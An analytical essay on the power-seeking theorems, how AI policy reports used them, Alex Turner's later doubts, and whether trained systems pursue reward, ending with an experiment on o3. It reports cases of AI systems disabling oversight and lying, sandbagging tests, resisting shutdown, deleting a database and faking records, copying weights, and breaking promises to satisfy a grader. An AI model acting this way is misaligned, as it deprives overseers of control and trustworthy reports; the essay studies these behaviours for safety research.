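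The report now divides the risk into two questions, whether future AI systems will be able to undermine human control and whether they would use that ability. The mathematical models bear on the second question. The report first describes how training can give a system the wrong goal, either because people reward the wrong thing or because the system draws the wrong lesson from correct rewards. It then uses the models to argue that wrong goals, once a capable system has them, will "disproportionately lead to control-undermining behaviour". Carlsmith's argument uses instrumental convergence for the same purpose.

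Putting Krakovna and Kramár first was an improvement, because they consider only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, whereas Turner's theorems count all the ways of reassigning rewards to states, including many that training would rule out. The January report accordingly claims that "most possible ways to generalise from training inputs" would lead a sufficiently capable, goal-directed system to seek power. That partly answers the objection that developers don't choose goals at random, because the rewards developers choose can still leave open what the system will do in new situations.

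It does not fully answer the objection, as the writers recognised when they noted that some key models "wrongly assume, for the sake of simplicity" that all the possible ways of generalising are equally likely. The result for the patient agent, which avoids shutdown under 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the rewards, depends heavily on this assumption. If the agent never reaches shutdown or any of the exits in training, all 24 assignments fit what it has experienced. If they are also equally likely, the agent avoids shutdown with a probability of 75 percent.

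Now suppose that people rewarded the agent throughout training for deferring to them, making each of the six assignments that favour shutdown nine times as likely as each of the other 18. The agent then accepts shutdown with a probability of 54 in 72, also 75 percent. Both cases have the same number of assignments on each side, so counting them can't tell us which case we are in. To find out, researchers would have to learn how training affects what a system does in unfamiliar situations, and the writers said strong conclusions would require this work.

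They had a second, more basic doubt about the models, many of which refer to an AI system's "goals". Researchers don't understand this concept well and can't directly observe goals in general-purpose AI systems. The writers hoped experiments would help confirm the models or cast doubt on how informative they are. They also listed "more realistic mathematical models" among the main gaps in the evidence.

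The informal explanation is less careful. The writers say that most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer's control, because the overseer might interfere, and they quote Russell's line that "you can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". They conclude that the system has an incentive to evade control. But an overseer can also help a system, and an escape attempt can fail. In the earlier version of the example where people try to keep the agent out of the room, an agent with a one-in-four chance of getting in accepts shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases.

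The two editions mention some of the theorems' limits and leave out others:

| Limit | May 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Real goals are not random, or not all equally likely | Mentioned | Mentioned |
| Researchers don't know what an AI system's "goals" are | Omitted | Mentioned |
| A philosopher disputes some of the conclusions | Mentioned | Omitted |
| Turner's 2021 results require certain symmetries | Omitted | Omitted |
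| The result about shutdown requires a very patient agent | Omitted | Omitted |
| "Most" can mean as few as half in Turner's results | Omitted | Omitted |

For a government deciding what to do, the first two rows matter more than the last three, because even if the symmetries held perfectly and "most" meant 99 percent, the theorems would still describe possible goals, not the goals that training produces. The writers chose their warnings well, but the box of key points contains none of them. A minister who read only the box would learn that mathematics was advancing the debate, but not that the main mathematical models made an assumption the writers considered false.

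### The report of February 2026

In the third edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) dropped the mathematical argument from the section on loss of control. They also removed mathematical research from the key points and the need for better mathematical models from the gaps in the evidence. The gaps they now list include a lack of detailed descriptions of how a loss of control could happen and of ways to judge when a model has become dangerous enough to require action.

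The writers say that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people intend, might give false information, hide what it is doing or resist shutdown "to continue pursuing such goals". This keeps part of the older idea, instrumental convergence, but without a theorem or any claim about most goals.

The section now relies mostly on experiments. In one laboratory study, researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", and the models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions. OpenAI's o3 model wrote in its reasoning that it might be taking a test.

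These results give governments more concrete evidence than a count of reward functions, but they also leave the real-world risk uncertain. Researchers had set up the situations, sometimes with instructions that strongly encouraged the behaviour. Bengio and colleagues reported that models did not show these abilities consistently in ordinary use, and that when they did in the laboratory, they usually failed in basic ways or got caught. They concluded that there was still too little evidence to tell whether or how such behaviour would become a real risk of losing control.

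The writers don't explain why they left the mathematics out, so the omission doesn't show that they judged the theorems wrong or irrelevant. They had many more experiments to report than in 2024, and they had narrowed the report to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. The team had also changed. Sören Mindermann, who was scientific lead for the first two editions, was an adviser during the planning phase of the third and then a consultant. He had written *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which uses the theorems, with Ngo and Chan.

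The third edition also adds a factor that the theorems can't address. Besides what an AI system can do and tends to do, it considers where people deploy the system. This includes the importance of the systems it interacts with, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. For example, an AI system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy itself that a customer-service chatbot lacks. Turner's method holds the world fixed and varies the goal, while regulators are closer to the opposite position because they can do little to inspect an AI system's goals but have some power over the permissions that companies give it.

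### Warning signs without a theorem

Other work for policymakers has also started from behaviour. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill of September 2025, defines a "loss-of-control scenario" to include a system that acts against instructions, changes its safety constraints without permission or subverts attempts to shut it down. An official could apply this definition without knowing whether most goals favour such conduct. The theory has at least a personal link to US policy, because Edouard Harris, who had extended Turner's work, co-wrote the action plan on AI that the company Gladstone AI produced for the State Department in 2024.

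*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, went further in this direction. It borrowed a method that intelligence agencies use to watch for an attack. Analysts first list *indicators*, things an adversary might do in preparation, and then look for *indications*, evidence that those things are happening. The method suits a national security audience, which is used to acting on incomplete evidence about an opponent's intentions.

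Two of their seven indicators are self-preserving behaviour and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted both as means that would serve many different goals, so the old argument now supplies signs to look for. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues state the argument informally, just after citing Bostrom, writing that superintelligent systems could pursue self-preservation, resources and the protection of their own goals "regardless" of their ultimate goals. Turner's theorems do not establish this for every goal. In the example of the patient agent, six of the 24 assignments make shutdown the best outcome.

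They also argue by analogy with the Soviet Union, where people lost control of a political system they had helped to create, and its leaders came to put the regime's survival ahead of the communist aims it was supposed to serve. In that case survival was a means that became an end, whereas an agent in the theorems keeps its goal and avoids shutdown only because doing so helps achieve that goal.

Most of their case consists of incidents and experiments. In 2025, an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing, then created more than 4,000 fake user records. In tests by the research group Palisade, OpenAI's o3 interfered with a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials while working on a task. Clearer instructions that shutdown took priority reduced the interference but did not eliminate it in every model.

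These examples are easier to grasp than a theorem, but writers can easily drop their qualifications too. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues present the story of GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker as a system "independently determining" that deception was the best strategy, without mentioning that the Alignment Research Center had prompted the model to reason out loud as part of the test. They also describe models that copied what appeared to be their own weights (the numbers that training produces) to another server, but omit that researchers had told the models to pursue their goals at all costs.

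Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control "does not yet exist", but in their executive summary they promise to move the subject "from theoretical concern to real risk". They add that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a security priority. That may be a reasonable rule for a government to adopt, but neither the theorems nor the incidents show whether the chance is 2.5, 5 or 50 percent.

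### A proof as a means of persuasion

Among researchers, the theorems were valuable for their credibility as well as their content. In one forum discussion, a commenter thought that a NeurIPS paper was a better reference than Omohundro's essay for persuading people in machine learning. Omohundro had argued informally about systems that nobody knew how to build, while Turner and colleagues used the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, and their paper had passed review at one of the field's main conferences.

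But peer review supports only part of the argument. Reviewers can check that a proof is correct and that its result is interesting. Their approval does not cover the further assumptions needed to apply a result about finite Markov decision processes to a company's AI system, and most of the disagreement about risk is over those assumptions. Peer review gave a machine-learning researcher who had dismissed Omohundro's essay as speculation a good reason to take the NeurIPS paper more seriously, but a much weaker reason to accept the conclusion that both were cited for.

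The paper's title made the confusion more likely. In 2021, a critic complained that *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* suggests that the paper proves the core argument for AI risk. The complaint is fair, because "optimal", "tend" and "power" all have technical meanings in the paper that the title doesn't explain.

Even with those meanings, the title's claim has exceptions. In one small environment in the paper, for example, the optimal action usually leads to less POWER. Turner and colleagues explain all this, but far more people see the title and abstract than read the paper, and OpenAI's summary in the GPT-4 system card was close to the abstract.

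Qualifications seem more likely to be repeated when they are stated in separate sentences than when they are part of a definition. Both of the international reports that used the mathematics warned that real goals are not random, which is easy to understand, but neither explained that "most" might mean half. A writer who repeats "most goals" copies the paper accurately but still misleads readers, because "most" ordinarily means a clear majority, and the phrase also sounds like a claim about the goals AI systems are likely to have.

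Writers for the general public can argue for AI risk without the proof, since a theorem about Markov decision processes would add little for readers unfamiliar with them. Nate Soares, who had worked with Benson-Tilsen on the 2016 formal model, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2025. The book makes its case largely through parables and an invented story about an AI that escapes its developers.

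Sceptics have also criticised the informal version of the power-seeking argument. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, mocked it in the title of a 2023 essay: anyone who wishes to make an apple pie must first become dictator of the universe. This is a good objection to the idea that almost any goal calls for unlimited power, since a baker needs only modest resources, such as flour and apples. It doesn't apply to Turner's theorems, which compare being shut down with having several options left. They don't show that an agent with enough options to make its pie would go on to collect more.

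## What has Alex Turner said about the theorems since?

Since 2022, Turner has argued that his papers applied sound mathematics to the wrong thing, because they treated the reward function used in training as the goal of the system that training produces. Richard Ngo had raised a similar objection with him earlier, when the theorems still covered only optimal agents, but Turner resisted it.

### The dispute with Richard Ngo

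Their exchange took place in the comments on an online forum. Turner claimed that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. His informal argument was that reward functions usually add up points over time, so an agent that has found a reliable way of earning points can keep using it to earn more, and therefore has reason to protect itself. He conceded that this might not hold for goals defined over the whole history of the universe, because almost any behaviour is a perfect way of pursuing some goal of that kind.

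Ngo replied that the outcome depends on how the agent develops. If engineers took a highly intelligent planner with no goals yet and trained it on a random reward function, it would probably come to want things like survival. But if they started with a randomly initialised neural network, it would probably get stuck in mediocre behaviour and never form anything like a goal. People also control the rewards until a system becomes highly capable, so they might end up with an intelligent system that lacks whatever large-scale ambition requires.

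Turner agreed that the path of training matters. Ngo then made the stronger claim that thinking about optimal policies at all was misguided. The optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive success, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons, and a person with that brain would probably be born knowing an enormous amount. Thinking about that policy doesn't help predict what actual people do.

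Turner defended studying optimal policies by saying that some learning algorithms provably reach them, so researchers should know how such policies behave. He argued that anyone who thinks a system would be dangerous at the optimum but safe on the way to it should have a strong explanation. He admitted in a footnote that the proofs he had in mind cover simple algorithms that nobody uses for real tasks, and Ngo added that almost none of the proofs apply to neural networks. Ngo also said that he knew almost nothing about optimal play in the video game StarCraft, yet could make useful claims about DeepMind's StarCraft player, AlphaStar, including that it would not take over the world.

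Turner compared his method to the physicist's spherical cow. He thought someone who starts with a spherical cow and then considers which real features are worth adding will do better than someone who says nobody should think about spherical cows. Ngo replied that simple models aren't necessarily useful, and that some leave people understanding less than before. He saw an optimal policy as a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases. He thought Turner had in effect given the cow infinite mass, so the model seemed to predict a cow rolling downhill when it really predicted a black hole swallowing the bottom of the hill.

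Turner accepted that some arguments about optimal agents go wrong in this way. Suppose the laws of physics would give godlike power to anyone who performed some convoluted series of actions. Performing those actions would be optimal for nearly every agent, but that doesn't mean we should expect a real agent to discover them. He thought shutdown was different, because people can already see that most goals are easier to achieve if the agent keeps running, and a smarter agent could see it too. Similarly, he couldn't predict how Garry Kasparov would open a chess game, but he was confident that Kasparov would not let him checkmate in two moves.

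This is a good answer to the complaint about infinite mass. To choose well, the patient agent in the example only has to compare the reward at shutdown with the best of three others, which doesn't take superhuman intelligence. Turner and Tadepalli later proved a version of the result that does not assume optimality.

But the prediction about Kasparov works because we know that he is trying to win, and Ngo doubted that we would know the equivalent about a trained system. He wrote that agents pursue the goals they have learned, and that the goals they could learn may be very different from the set of possible reward functions. If neural networks were good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to plan for outcomes, training on almost any reward function would produce a system that did well and never sought power. Turner agreed that this was important, but he remained "highly skeptical"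 that the idealised theory made anyone's reasoning worse.

Turner later added a note to the thread, saying that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that not listening to him "was a serious error" that had made Turner's work much less useful. He kept one claim, that the theorems give interesting results about systems that plan using some internal measure of how good outcomes are.

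Ngo also treated the theorems as having some value. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, which he co-wrote, cites them. It proposes analysing learned goals in terms of retargetability, which is close to the use Turner still defends.

### The summer of 2022

In the abstract of his doctoral thesis, posted online on 23 June 2022, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", since most possible goals conflict with human ones. This is about the strongest reading of the theorems he ever published. "Very probably" goes beyond the 2021 guarantee of "at least half", and the theorems don't show that most goals conflict with human ones.

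Turner began publicly backing away from the theorems within weeks. In a retrospective on his PhD that July, he wrote that he should have stopped working on power-seeking "way earlier". He said he had stayed with clearly bounded problems because proving new theorems felt good, whether or not they mattered for alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want).

A commenter asked why, since understanding power-seeking seemed useful. Turner replied by asking whether anyone could imagine looking back and concluding that alignment might not have been solved without his work on power-seeking. He thought not, although he admitted that this question can make almost any research look small. The commenter could imagine it, because others might use Turner's definitions to design systems that have no incentive to seek power, or that seek it only within safe limits.

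At this point Turner complained about how he had spent his time, but he did not yet say that the papers misled people. He was still proud of them and of having kept the thesis focused on the dangers of advanced AI. He wrote that instrumental convergence had been a mystery to him in 2019, "and now it's not".

Turner made a more serious criticism later the same month. The first entry on his web page of significant mistakes is dated 25 July 2022 and headed "Not realizing that reward is not the optimization target". He had spent thousands of hours on theorems about agents that were optimal or had a good enough learning algorithm, and only afterwards saw that training a system with rewards does not necessarily make it try to get reward. He wrote that the realisation "opened up a crack" in his whole view of alignment.

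The idea had grown out of conversations with the researcher Quintin Pope earlier in 2022. Pope wondered why neuroscientists, who know how the brain's reward system works, don't stimulate their own. Turner and Pope developed *shard theory*, which holds that training gives a system many separate influences on its decisions ("shards"), each active in certain situations. They thought this described both people and AI systems better than a single fixed goal does. The power-seeking theorems assume an agent with a single fixed goal, so a researcher who came to believe shard theory would naturally lose interest in them.

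### A partial defence of the second paper

Turner still thought the 2022 paper was worth promoting, and he recommended it over the first for explaining the danger of power-seeking to machine-learning researchers. In a post announcing it, he wrote that the first paper makes the mistake about reward "super strongly" and that the second makes it less strongly, partly because he had edited the text after noticing the problem. He also called the focus on optimal policies misleading for alignment work. The second paper had moved away from that focus, and he thought its theorems had a chance of applying to realistic agents and training processes.

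Even so, he wrote that whenever he imagined posting the paper, he felt that sharing the result would "just make it worse", because he thought the usual worries about AI systems that maximise a utility function were subtly misguided. By then he had added disclaimers about reward to the first paper. He thought these made it passable, and he still considered that paper well written within its scope.

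In a footnote, Turner even counted the first paper's gloomier view of AI risk in its favour. In a further footnote, from September 2024, he says that he no longer feels so gloomy about the technical problem of alignment. So he still agreed with the warning that people drew from the first paper for some time after he had rejected its central assumption.

### The essay of March 2024

Turner (2024) was much harsher in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, an essay on existential risk that he posted on 5 March and had first written as a memo for a retreat. He worried that lobbyists and researchers in Washington were basing policy requests on unsound arguments. He traced one error to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which describes reinforcement learning as typically producing a system that tries to maximise a reward signal. Because of that idea, Turner wrote, "I personally misdirected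 thousands of hours on proving power-seeking theorems".

Turner's main target in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* was a different argument, that training will probably produce systems that scheme against people because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. He replied that counting possibilities this way is a poor guide to what training produces. In a footnote, he joked that he was something of an expert on "irrelevant counting arguments" because he had written two papers on them, and he named both power-seeking papers.

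This is hard to reconcile with his earlier defence of the second paper. If its theorem is irrelevant because it counts parameter settings, it can't also be a promising way to reason about real training. Turner did not explain the change, and a joke in a footnote is a poor basis for deciding which view he held more firmly. The harsher view fits the theorem better, because dropping the assumption of optimality extended the result to more kinds of agent but left it a count of parameter settings.

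Turner said that several arguments for expecting disaster are weak and that he had become more optimistic after discarding them. But he said he was not arguing that alignment is easy, and he still worried about people building AI agents and giving them large-scale projects, about misuse by governments, and about competition pushing companies to hand over decisions to machines. He supported testing models for signs of scheming, and rules requiring specific countermeasures if anyone observes an AI system seeking power by itself.

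Turner's claim also excluded systems that developers deliberately train to be autonomous. It covered models that learn mainly by predicting text and then receive a little reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reader asked about training a system for an extremely long time on the results of its actions, until it learns to pursue outcomes in all sorts of circumstances. Turner agreed that this "could be a very bad idea", because training for agency might well produce agency with a broad scope, though he didn't think disaster was the default even then. Other commenters pointed out that companies were already using more reinforcement learning than his description allowed, for instance on coding tasks. His reassurance applies to fewer systems as companies do more of this training.

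One critic revived an argument that Turner had once used against Ngo. The critic wrote that if an AI system would be dangerous even when training works perfectly, imperfect training is very unlikely to make it safe. The critic compared expecting otherwise to hoping that a rocket will reach the moon because the equations leave out some errors. The comparison is fair if safety is a small target, since errors rarely help anyone hit one. It's less convincing if many of the things a system could learn are harmless and developers can notice and correct some of the others. The theorems can't be used to estimate how small the target is, because they don't describe what training produces.

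### "Sometimes I fantasize about retracting"

In October 2024, Turner added reflections to a summary of his research, writing that he was "conflicted" about the power-seeking papers. Looking back at the 281 theorems in his thesis made him happy and proud, and he thought he had found elegant definitions for ideas previously discussed only informally. But he also thought the papers had the "brash, loud confusion" he associated with the online discussion of AI risk around 2018, because they implicitly treated reward as the agent's goal.

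Turner added, "Sometimes I fantasize about retracting *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*". His reason was that the paper might be misleading people into thinking optimal policies are "practically relevant for forecasting power-seeking behavior" that arises from reinforcement learning.

Authors usually retract a paper because its results are wrong or no longer trustworthy. Turner objects to the conclusion that people draw from a correct result. Retraction would be a strange remedy for that, since it would suggest to most readers that the proofs had failed. The disclaimers he had already added address the mistaken conclusion, at least for people who read the paper itself.

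In the same reflections, Turner gives another reason for his optimism that has little to do with the theorems. In 2018 he had expected advanced AI to come from robots and from agents competing in simulated games, but it came from systems that learn language and, with it, human concepts. He found it hard to imagine such a system understanding that someone wanted a clean room and then breaking the vases to clean it faster.

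In Turner's view, the theorems are still informative about one kind of agent. In the post on the second paper, he described this kind as decision-makers that "care about things", for example by choosing plans according to how many diamonds each would produce. In the example of the patient agent, suppose the numbers 10, 6, 3 and 0 are scores that the agent itself gives to the four outcomes when it plans. Then it avoids shutdown in 18 of the 24 cases, as before. If the numbers are instead rewards that engineers give during training, we can't infer anything about the agent's behaviour from this count until someone shows that the agent has adopted those numbers as its own scores.

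In his *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Turner mentioned the probability that seeking power is optimal, then added in brackets "or that power-seeking behavior is learned", depending on which danger one has in mind. His theorems concern whether seeking power is optimal, but he now thinks whether it is learned matters more for systems trained by reinforcement learning.

### A different argument for power-seeking

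Turner offered an answer to that question in late 2024 in *Intrinsic power seeking*, where he argued that AI agents might come to want power for its own sake, in addition to any instrumental reasons they have for seeking it. People will train AI systems to complete tasks reliably and without supervision. Many tasks involve gaining some kind of power, such as money or computing capacity, so training will repeatedly reinforce gaining it. The parts of the system that training strengthens may then lead it to seek power for itself, not just for the user.

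He imagined an agent that earns money online for its user and skims a little into its own Bitcoin wallet, or that always reserves slightly more computing capacity than it needs. A more dangerous one might run a copy of itself on other computers "just in case", and explain in its reasoning that this is the best way to serve the user. Such a system wouldn't need a secret long-term plan, and it might even care about people.

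This argument does not rely on the theorems, because it concerns the tasks that people actually set, not all the goals an agent could have. It closely resembles the suggestion by Ngo and his co-authors that training might make acquiring resources a goal in itself.

The writer Gwern replied that he saw no difference between this and ordinary instrumental convergence. He argued that keeping some savings or a little spare computing capacity is like buying insurance, and that an agent that never did so would be a bad agent for any purpose. Another commenter paraphrased Turner's answer, which was that the parts of the system he had in mind simply seek power, rather than seeking it as part of some larger plan. Gwern said he did not understand the answer.

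Turner's distinction matters in practice because an agent that wants computing capacity only to finish a task has no reason to keep it afterwards, while an agent that has come to value it may go on collecting it. The two could be hard to tell apart during the task. Turner concluded that judging an agent by its actions or results might not be enough, because rewarding a useful action could strengthen either motive.

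Turner made two predictions, which he admitted were vague, about systems built within the following three years. He expected that AI agents would be easier to steer towards power than towards other goals, and that they would seek power in situations unlike their training, but in ways that don't look like parts of a larger plan. Gwern thought both predictions already seemed true, and that ordinary instrumental convergence would also lead one to expect them. If Gwern is right, confirming the predictions would not show that Turner's explanation is correct.

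### Is an author's change of mind evidence?

Turner still stands by the proofs, and his later statements are not evidence against them, since whether a theorem follows from its assumptions doesn't depend on its author's opinion of it. The statements are some evidence about how far the results apply, at least for readers who can't judge that directly, because Turner knows the papers as well as anyone and had a strong incentive to defend the best-known work of his early career.

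But the note to Ngo, the list of mistakes, the 2024 essay and the talk of retraction largely express one change of mind, so it would be a mistake to count them separately. That change came with Turner's move to shard theory. In a January 2025 entry on his list of mistakes, he reported that a method he had developed for steering language models had failed to beat simpler methods at making the models more truthful. He called this slight evidence against shard theory and against his own understanding of how the models work.

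Other researchers who knew the theorems well continued the work. The year after Turner turned away from the theorems, Krakovna and Kramár (2023) built on them in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, adding the effects of training, which Turner had come to think were missing. This suggests that they saw the gap as a reason to extend the work rather than abandon it.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* cited the theorems eight months after Turner first listed his mistake about reward, and the interim international report cited them two months after his essay of March 2024. The timing doesn't make the citations wrong, since a paper can support a claim even if its author has lost faith in it. But Turner's statements gave writers a good reason to reread Turner's papers before relying on them, especially to check how they get from reward to goals.

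Anyone can make that check without relying on Turner. The 2021 paper's definition of POWER does treat reward as the agent's goal, as he says. Whether real training produces agents that pursue reward is a question about neural networks, and proving theorems about ideal agents gave Turner no special authority on it. In his PhD retrospective, he listed a habit of glossing over confusing claims from high-status people as one of his own mistakes, and someone who dropped the theorems only because Turner did would be making the same mistake.

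## Do trained systems pursue reward?

Turner discounts the theorems mainly because he thinks that rewarding a system in training does not necessarily make it pursue reward. He argued for this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), disputing textbooks that describe a reinforcement-learning agent as trying to collect as much reward as it can.

Turner defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the completed task over the completed task without reward. By this definition, someone who would choose the pleasure of eating pizza over the pizza itself is a reward optimizer, at least about pizza. Turner guessed in a footnote that most people would make that choice unless they were really hungry. So he accepted that reward can be part of what a trained mind wants, and he expected it to be a secondary motive in intelligent AI systems.

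### How reward changes a network

In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to *policy-gradient* methods that don't use a model of the world to plan. These methods directly adjust how likely a system is to take each action. The classic example, REINFORCE, dates from 1992, and developers of language models mostly use its descendants. In the simplest version, an agent in state s takes action a and receives reward R, and the algorithm then makes this change:

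θ ← θ + α · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable numbers, π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s, and α sets the general size of the changes. The last term, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction that shifts the numbers to make that action more likely. R only multiplies the shift, so a large reward makes the action much more likely next time, a small one makes it slightly more likely, and a reward of zero changes nothing. The agent doesn't need to know what R was, or want it, for the formula to apply.

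In Turner's example, an AI puts rubbish in a bin, and a person then presses a button that delivers the reward. Suppose such a robot has three possible actions. It collects rubbish half the time, which earns 1; presses the button itself once in a million actions, which earns 10; and wanders about the rest of the time, which earns 0. The robot has one adjustable score for each action, the standard "softmax" formula turns the scores into probabilities, and α is 1.

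| | Collects | Wanders | Presses the button |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50.0% | 50.0% | 1 in a million |
| After collecting once | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0.89 in a million |
| After pressing the button once instead | 11.7% | 11.7% | 76.6% |

The optimal policy for this reward function is to press the button every time. But collecting rubbish makes the robot less likely to press it, because the three probabilities must add up to one. The chance that the robot ever presses the button in 10,000 actions is below 1 percent, so it will probably learn to collect rubbish reliably without ever receiving the button's reward.

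The last row of the table shows how much this depends on luck. A single early press would make the robot press the button about three times out of four. Turner proposes keeping the button away from the AI until it can predict what pressing it would do. By then, he argues, the AI will care about something else, such as putting rubbish away. He expects it to leave the button alone because it will see that pressing the button would train it to press buttons, and that less rubbish would end up in the bin.

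Turner points out that this is an argument from instrumental convergence. The essay that undermined the theorems' main assumption therefore relied on the idea that the theorems were meant to make precise. Quintin Pope remarked that such an AI would probably want control of the button anyway, to prevent changes to its values that it didn't endorse. He called that power-seeking rather than reward-seeking.

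### From actions to motives

The formula describes which actions become more likely. To infer what a system wants, Turner had to make an assumption about the thoughts behind those actions. He assumed that a robot putting rubbish away is "thinking about" rubbish, so training strengthens its tendency to notice rubbish and pick it up. One could object that the robot might be thinking about reward from the start. Turner replied that if the rubbish is in a blue room, the robot could equally be thinking about blue walls, and he saw no reason to single out either possibility.

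He gave a similar answer to the argument that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training also selects for agents that reach the goal and for agents that reach red things. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but it did not produce people who make that their main aim. A commenter thought the evolution example was weaker than it looks, because people have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and further selection would strengthen it.

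Turner also addressed the convergence proofs he had once cited against Ngo. These show that certain algorithms eventually find the optimal policy if they explore enough. If the largest reward in the world came from taking drugs on another continent, such an algorithm would eventually lead the agent to go there. But an AI that tried every possible action at least once would soon destroy itself, so he did not expect anyone to train a general-purpose system that way.

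These arguments make a good case that training *need not* produce an agent that pursues reward, but a weaker case that it won't. Turner's essay originally described reward as reinforcing the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he conceded that this is not true in general, and wrote instead that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. Many different thoughts can lead to the same action, and we can't tell from the formula alone which of them an update will strengthen. Turner also admitted that changes to a neural network might not translate neatly into English.

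He left two further cases open. The first is an agent trained on many kinds of task, such as solving mazes and writing sonnets. Each task strengthens its own special skills, but all of them could strengthen thoughts about reward. The second, which he had not yet tried to analyse, is training that begins with a language model. Unlike a robot trained from scratch, which starts with no concept of reward, a language model has usually been trained on text about reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.

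### AlphaZero and other objections

The sharpest exchange followed Turner's 2024 essay, *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, and concerned AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for games such as chess and Go. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations of the game, using a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are, rather than simply repeating moves that worked before. A commenter argued that a system like this does optimise reward, because search corrects the network's mistakes, and with enough search the program would choose its moves by the true result of the game. Go programs of this type would give up territory when they were ahead to make victory safer, because they were rewarded for winning regardless of the margin.

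Turner disagreed. He said that the network had learned its estimates from past rewards, and that using search to improve on them did not mean the whole system pursued reward. It might instead pursue something that had correlated with reward, "like winning or capturing pieces". He would accept the point if most of the program's strength came from searching directly over reward. The commenter replied that the network only saves the search some work, so its errors don't change what the search is for.

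People who disagreed about whether trained systems pursue reward were partly arguing about different things. AlphaZero would never tamper with the computer that keeps the score, since it considers only legal moves. In that sense it doesn't pursue reward. But its reward function scores wins highly, and it chooses moves that lead towards wins. The power-seeking theorems require only this second kind of pursuit. They describe an agent that ranks states as the reward function does, whether or not it values the reward signal itself. AlphaZero comes fairly close to such an agent, though its environment is only a board game, in which nobody can switch it off.

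Other commenters thought Turner had considered too narrow a set of algorithms. One pointed out that Bostrom, whom the essay accused of a basic error, had been describing systems that learn to evaluate situations, as backgammon programs do. A defender of Turner answered that the core of the successful algorithms had hardly changed in three decades, and that people can dismiss any present evidence by saying future algorithms will be different.

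The defender had a point about the algorithms, but the same formula can reinforce different behavior on different tasks. Turner's reassurance was about models lightly fine-tuned on human ratings of their answers. On a long programming task where an automatic test determines the reward, it can help a model to work out what the test checks. If the model does this and scores well, the formula strengthens that reasoning along with everything else the model did. By Turner's own account of training, the model should then reason about reward more.

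Another commenter pointed out that training optimises a system *for* reward but doesn't make it *optimal* for reward. The commenter thought Bostrom had confused the two, but also warned against the opposite mistake of assuming that such a simple update could never produce a system that plans. As the critic with the rocket comparison had argued, a system that falls short of the optimum isn't necessarily safe. For example, a robot that presses the button three times out of four is not optimal but is still a problem for its owner.

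### An experiment on o3

In training, an automatic process called a *grader* often scores a model's work. A model that aims to satisfy its grader will behave the same as one that aims to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader and checking whether its behaviour changed accordingly. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Turner's definition doesn't require the model to represent anything, but it does require the model to reliably pursue reward over the task when the two conflict.

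To instil beliefs about what the grader preferred, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained the model further on invented memos, articles and transcripts, about 4,600 for each belief. These documents described what various authorities preferred and never how an AI behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. The researchers didn't state the grader's preference in the prompt because the model might have disbelieved it, or taken it for a test and behaved accordingly.

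In early trials, a model that learned that one authority liked a certain style tended to generalize that preference to other authorities. So the researchers always gave two authorities conflicting preferences. For instance, one copy of a model learned that its grader preferred single quotation marks in computer code while OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones, and a second copy learned the reverse. If each copy used the marks that its grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preference over the leadership's.

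They applied this method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one capabilities-focused reinforcement-learning run that included no safety training. They retrained 36 copies of each version, one for every combination of three points of coding style, six pairings of four authorities, and both directions. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, European Union law. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader, while the balance between the other authorities changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

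The test with quotation marks involved no potential harm, so the researchers also tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but can complete its task only by breaking that promise.

| What the documents describe | Early version breaks its promise | Late version breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing the task, and the leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
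| The grader rewards honesty, and the leadership wants the task finished | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The second row comes closest to Turner's definition. There, the late version nearly always kept its promise, failing at the task the leadership wanted done in order to do what it believed would earn reward. Some of the honesty may have come from the documents, which discuss honesty a great deal. Both sets made the early version break its promise less often than before. But this can't explain why the late version broke its promise at close to its original rate after one set of documents and rarely after the other.

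In a transcript the researchers selected, the late version recalled that the leadership treated any lie as a failure. It then reasoned that its score would depend on passing tests, made the promise and broke it. The early and late versions differed in the same way on a second task, in which the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

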